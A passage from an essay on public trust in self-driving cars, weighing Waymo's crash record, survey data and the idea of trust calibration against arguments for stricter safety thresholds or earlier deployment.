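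The factor of 100 that Bloomfield and Rushby call "widely accepted" therefore has some support, but so does a factor of five. Waymo's injury crash rate, 5.6 times lower than that of human drivers, would meet the second standard but fall far short of the first. The factor of 100 also comes from comparing what people would like from a machine with what they currently tolerate from drivers, which makes the standard harder to meet.

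*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) summarises later work by Shariff and colleagues (2021), who attribute such demands partly to stronger moral outrage at deaths caused by machines and a preference for human control even when the outcome is the same. They also blame drivers' tendency to think they are better than average, but this seems to explain only a little of the distrust in YouGov's poll. The share choosing the human rose only from 65 to 72 per cent when the alternative was "a car driven by you" instead of one driven by an average person.

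No safety figure would be enough to win some people's trust. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a March 2026 survey in which trust stayed limited even when the question was about hypothetical, completely safe vehicles. Their reasons may have little to do with crashes. In YouGov's poll, 59 per cent listed job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share that listed technical malfunctions.

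### Matching trust to the machine

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. George McGee over-trusted Tesla's Autopilot when he reached for his phone. A person under-trusts a machine when they refuse its help even though it would do better than they would. These two errors harm different people and need different remedies. Both can be common at once, so a survey's average level of trust can't show whether trust is well calibrated.

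The AAA Foundation's survey suggests that drivers increasingly prefer partial automation, which steers and brakes while they supervise, and regard it as safer than they used to. Yet the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Comfort with robotaxis fell in the same years, while the evidence that Waymo's were safe was getting stronger.

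Lee and See also use the term resolution for how well people's trust distinguishes between more and less capable systems. If human drivers have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, one driverless taxi company has 0.7, and another has 7, then it would be a mistake to accept both companies or refuse both, because the first is safer than human drivers and the second is more dangerous. An advertising campaign for driverless cars in general would encourage people to ride with the safer company, but also with the more dangerous one. Publishing each company's crashes and mileage would help people tell them apart.

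People can trust a machine for how well it performs, how it works or why its makers built it. A crash record shows only how well it performs, so it won't reassure someone who suspects that the company would hide a bad result, and Cruise gave people reason to suspect this.

### The cost of waiting

Supporters of early deployment argue that more people will die if we wait for near-perfect machines. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND modelled the effect of allowing driverless cars in the United States once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver, and compared it with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. The early start saved more lives in most of their scenarios, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. This is because the cars start replacing worse drivers sooner, and driving more miles helps developers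 improve them.

Waymo's record allows a less speculative estimate. At its pace in early 2026, the fleet covers about 184 million miles a year. If the service were suspended for a year and average human drivers covered those miles instead, there would be roughly 570 more injury crashes, about 37 of them involving serious injury or death. Those numbers would grow with the fleet. The estimate assumes that the cars keep performing as they have. A company without such a record can't claim the same benefit for its own launch.

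One argument for holding self-driving cars to a higher safety standard is that companies deploy them to make money, while people on foot share the danger and can't refuse it. The best reply is that pedestrians already face danger from human drivers. If a machine would halve that risk, keeping it off the road because pedestrians haven't consented leaves them less safe. This reply fails if one group gets the benefit and another bears the added risk, so judging it requires separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers.

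A second reason for caution is uncertainty over who is responsible for a crash. A court can punish a careless driver, but a driverless taxi has no driver to punish, and 40 per cent of YouGov's respondents listed confusion over liability as a disadvantage of these taxis. Making a car ten times safer doesn't settle who pays when it crashes, but a law that names the responsible company, as Britain's does, deals with the problem directly.

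The argument from commercial motives is stronger. Companies decide when to launch and hold most of the evidence on whether the launch was justified, and one bad update can reach a whole fleet. A regulator therefore has reason to demand a safety margin in case the evidence is wrong. The margin should depend on the quality of the evidence and could shrink as independent data accumulates. A permanent factor of 100 would penalise a company that shares its data as heavily as one that withholds it.

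Supporters of a higher bar also warn that a public that feels ignored may ban the cars. This could happen, since 51 per cent of respondents in YouGov's poll opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own town and 31 per cent supported it. But 71 per cent of the same respondents favoured more regulation, which need not delay a safe service for long. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four Americans wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI, and riders wanted this as much as everyone else.

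Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who works with JD Power on its index, recommends setting clear conditions and "scaling only where evidence supports confidence". A company with a good record could then expand while a newcomer starts small. Some delay would remain, and people in the last cities to get driverless cars would suffer crashes that those cars would have avoided, though nobody could identify which ones.
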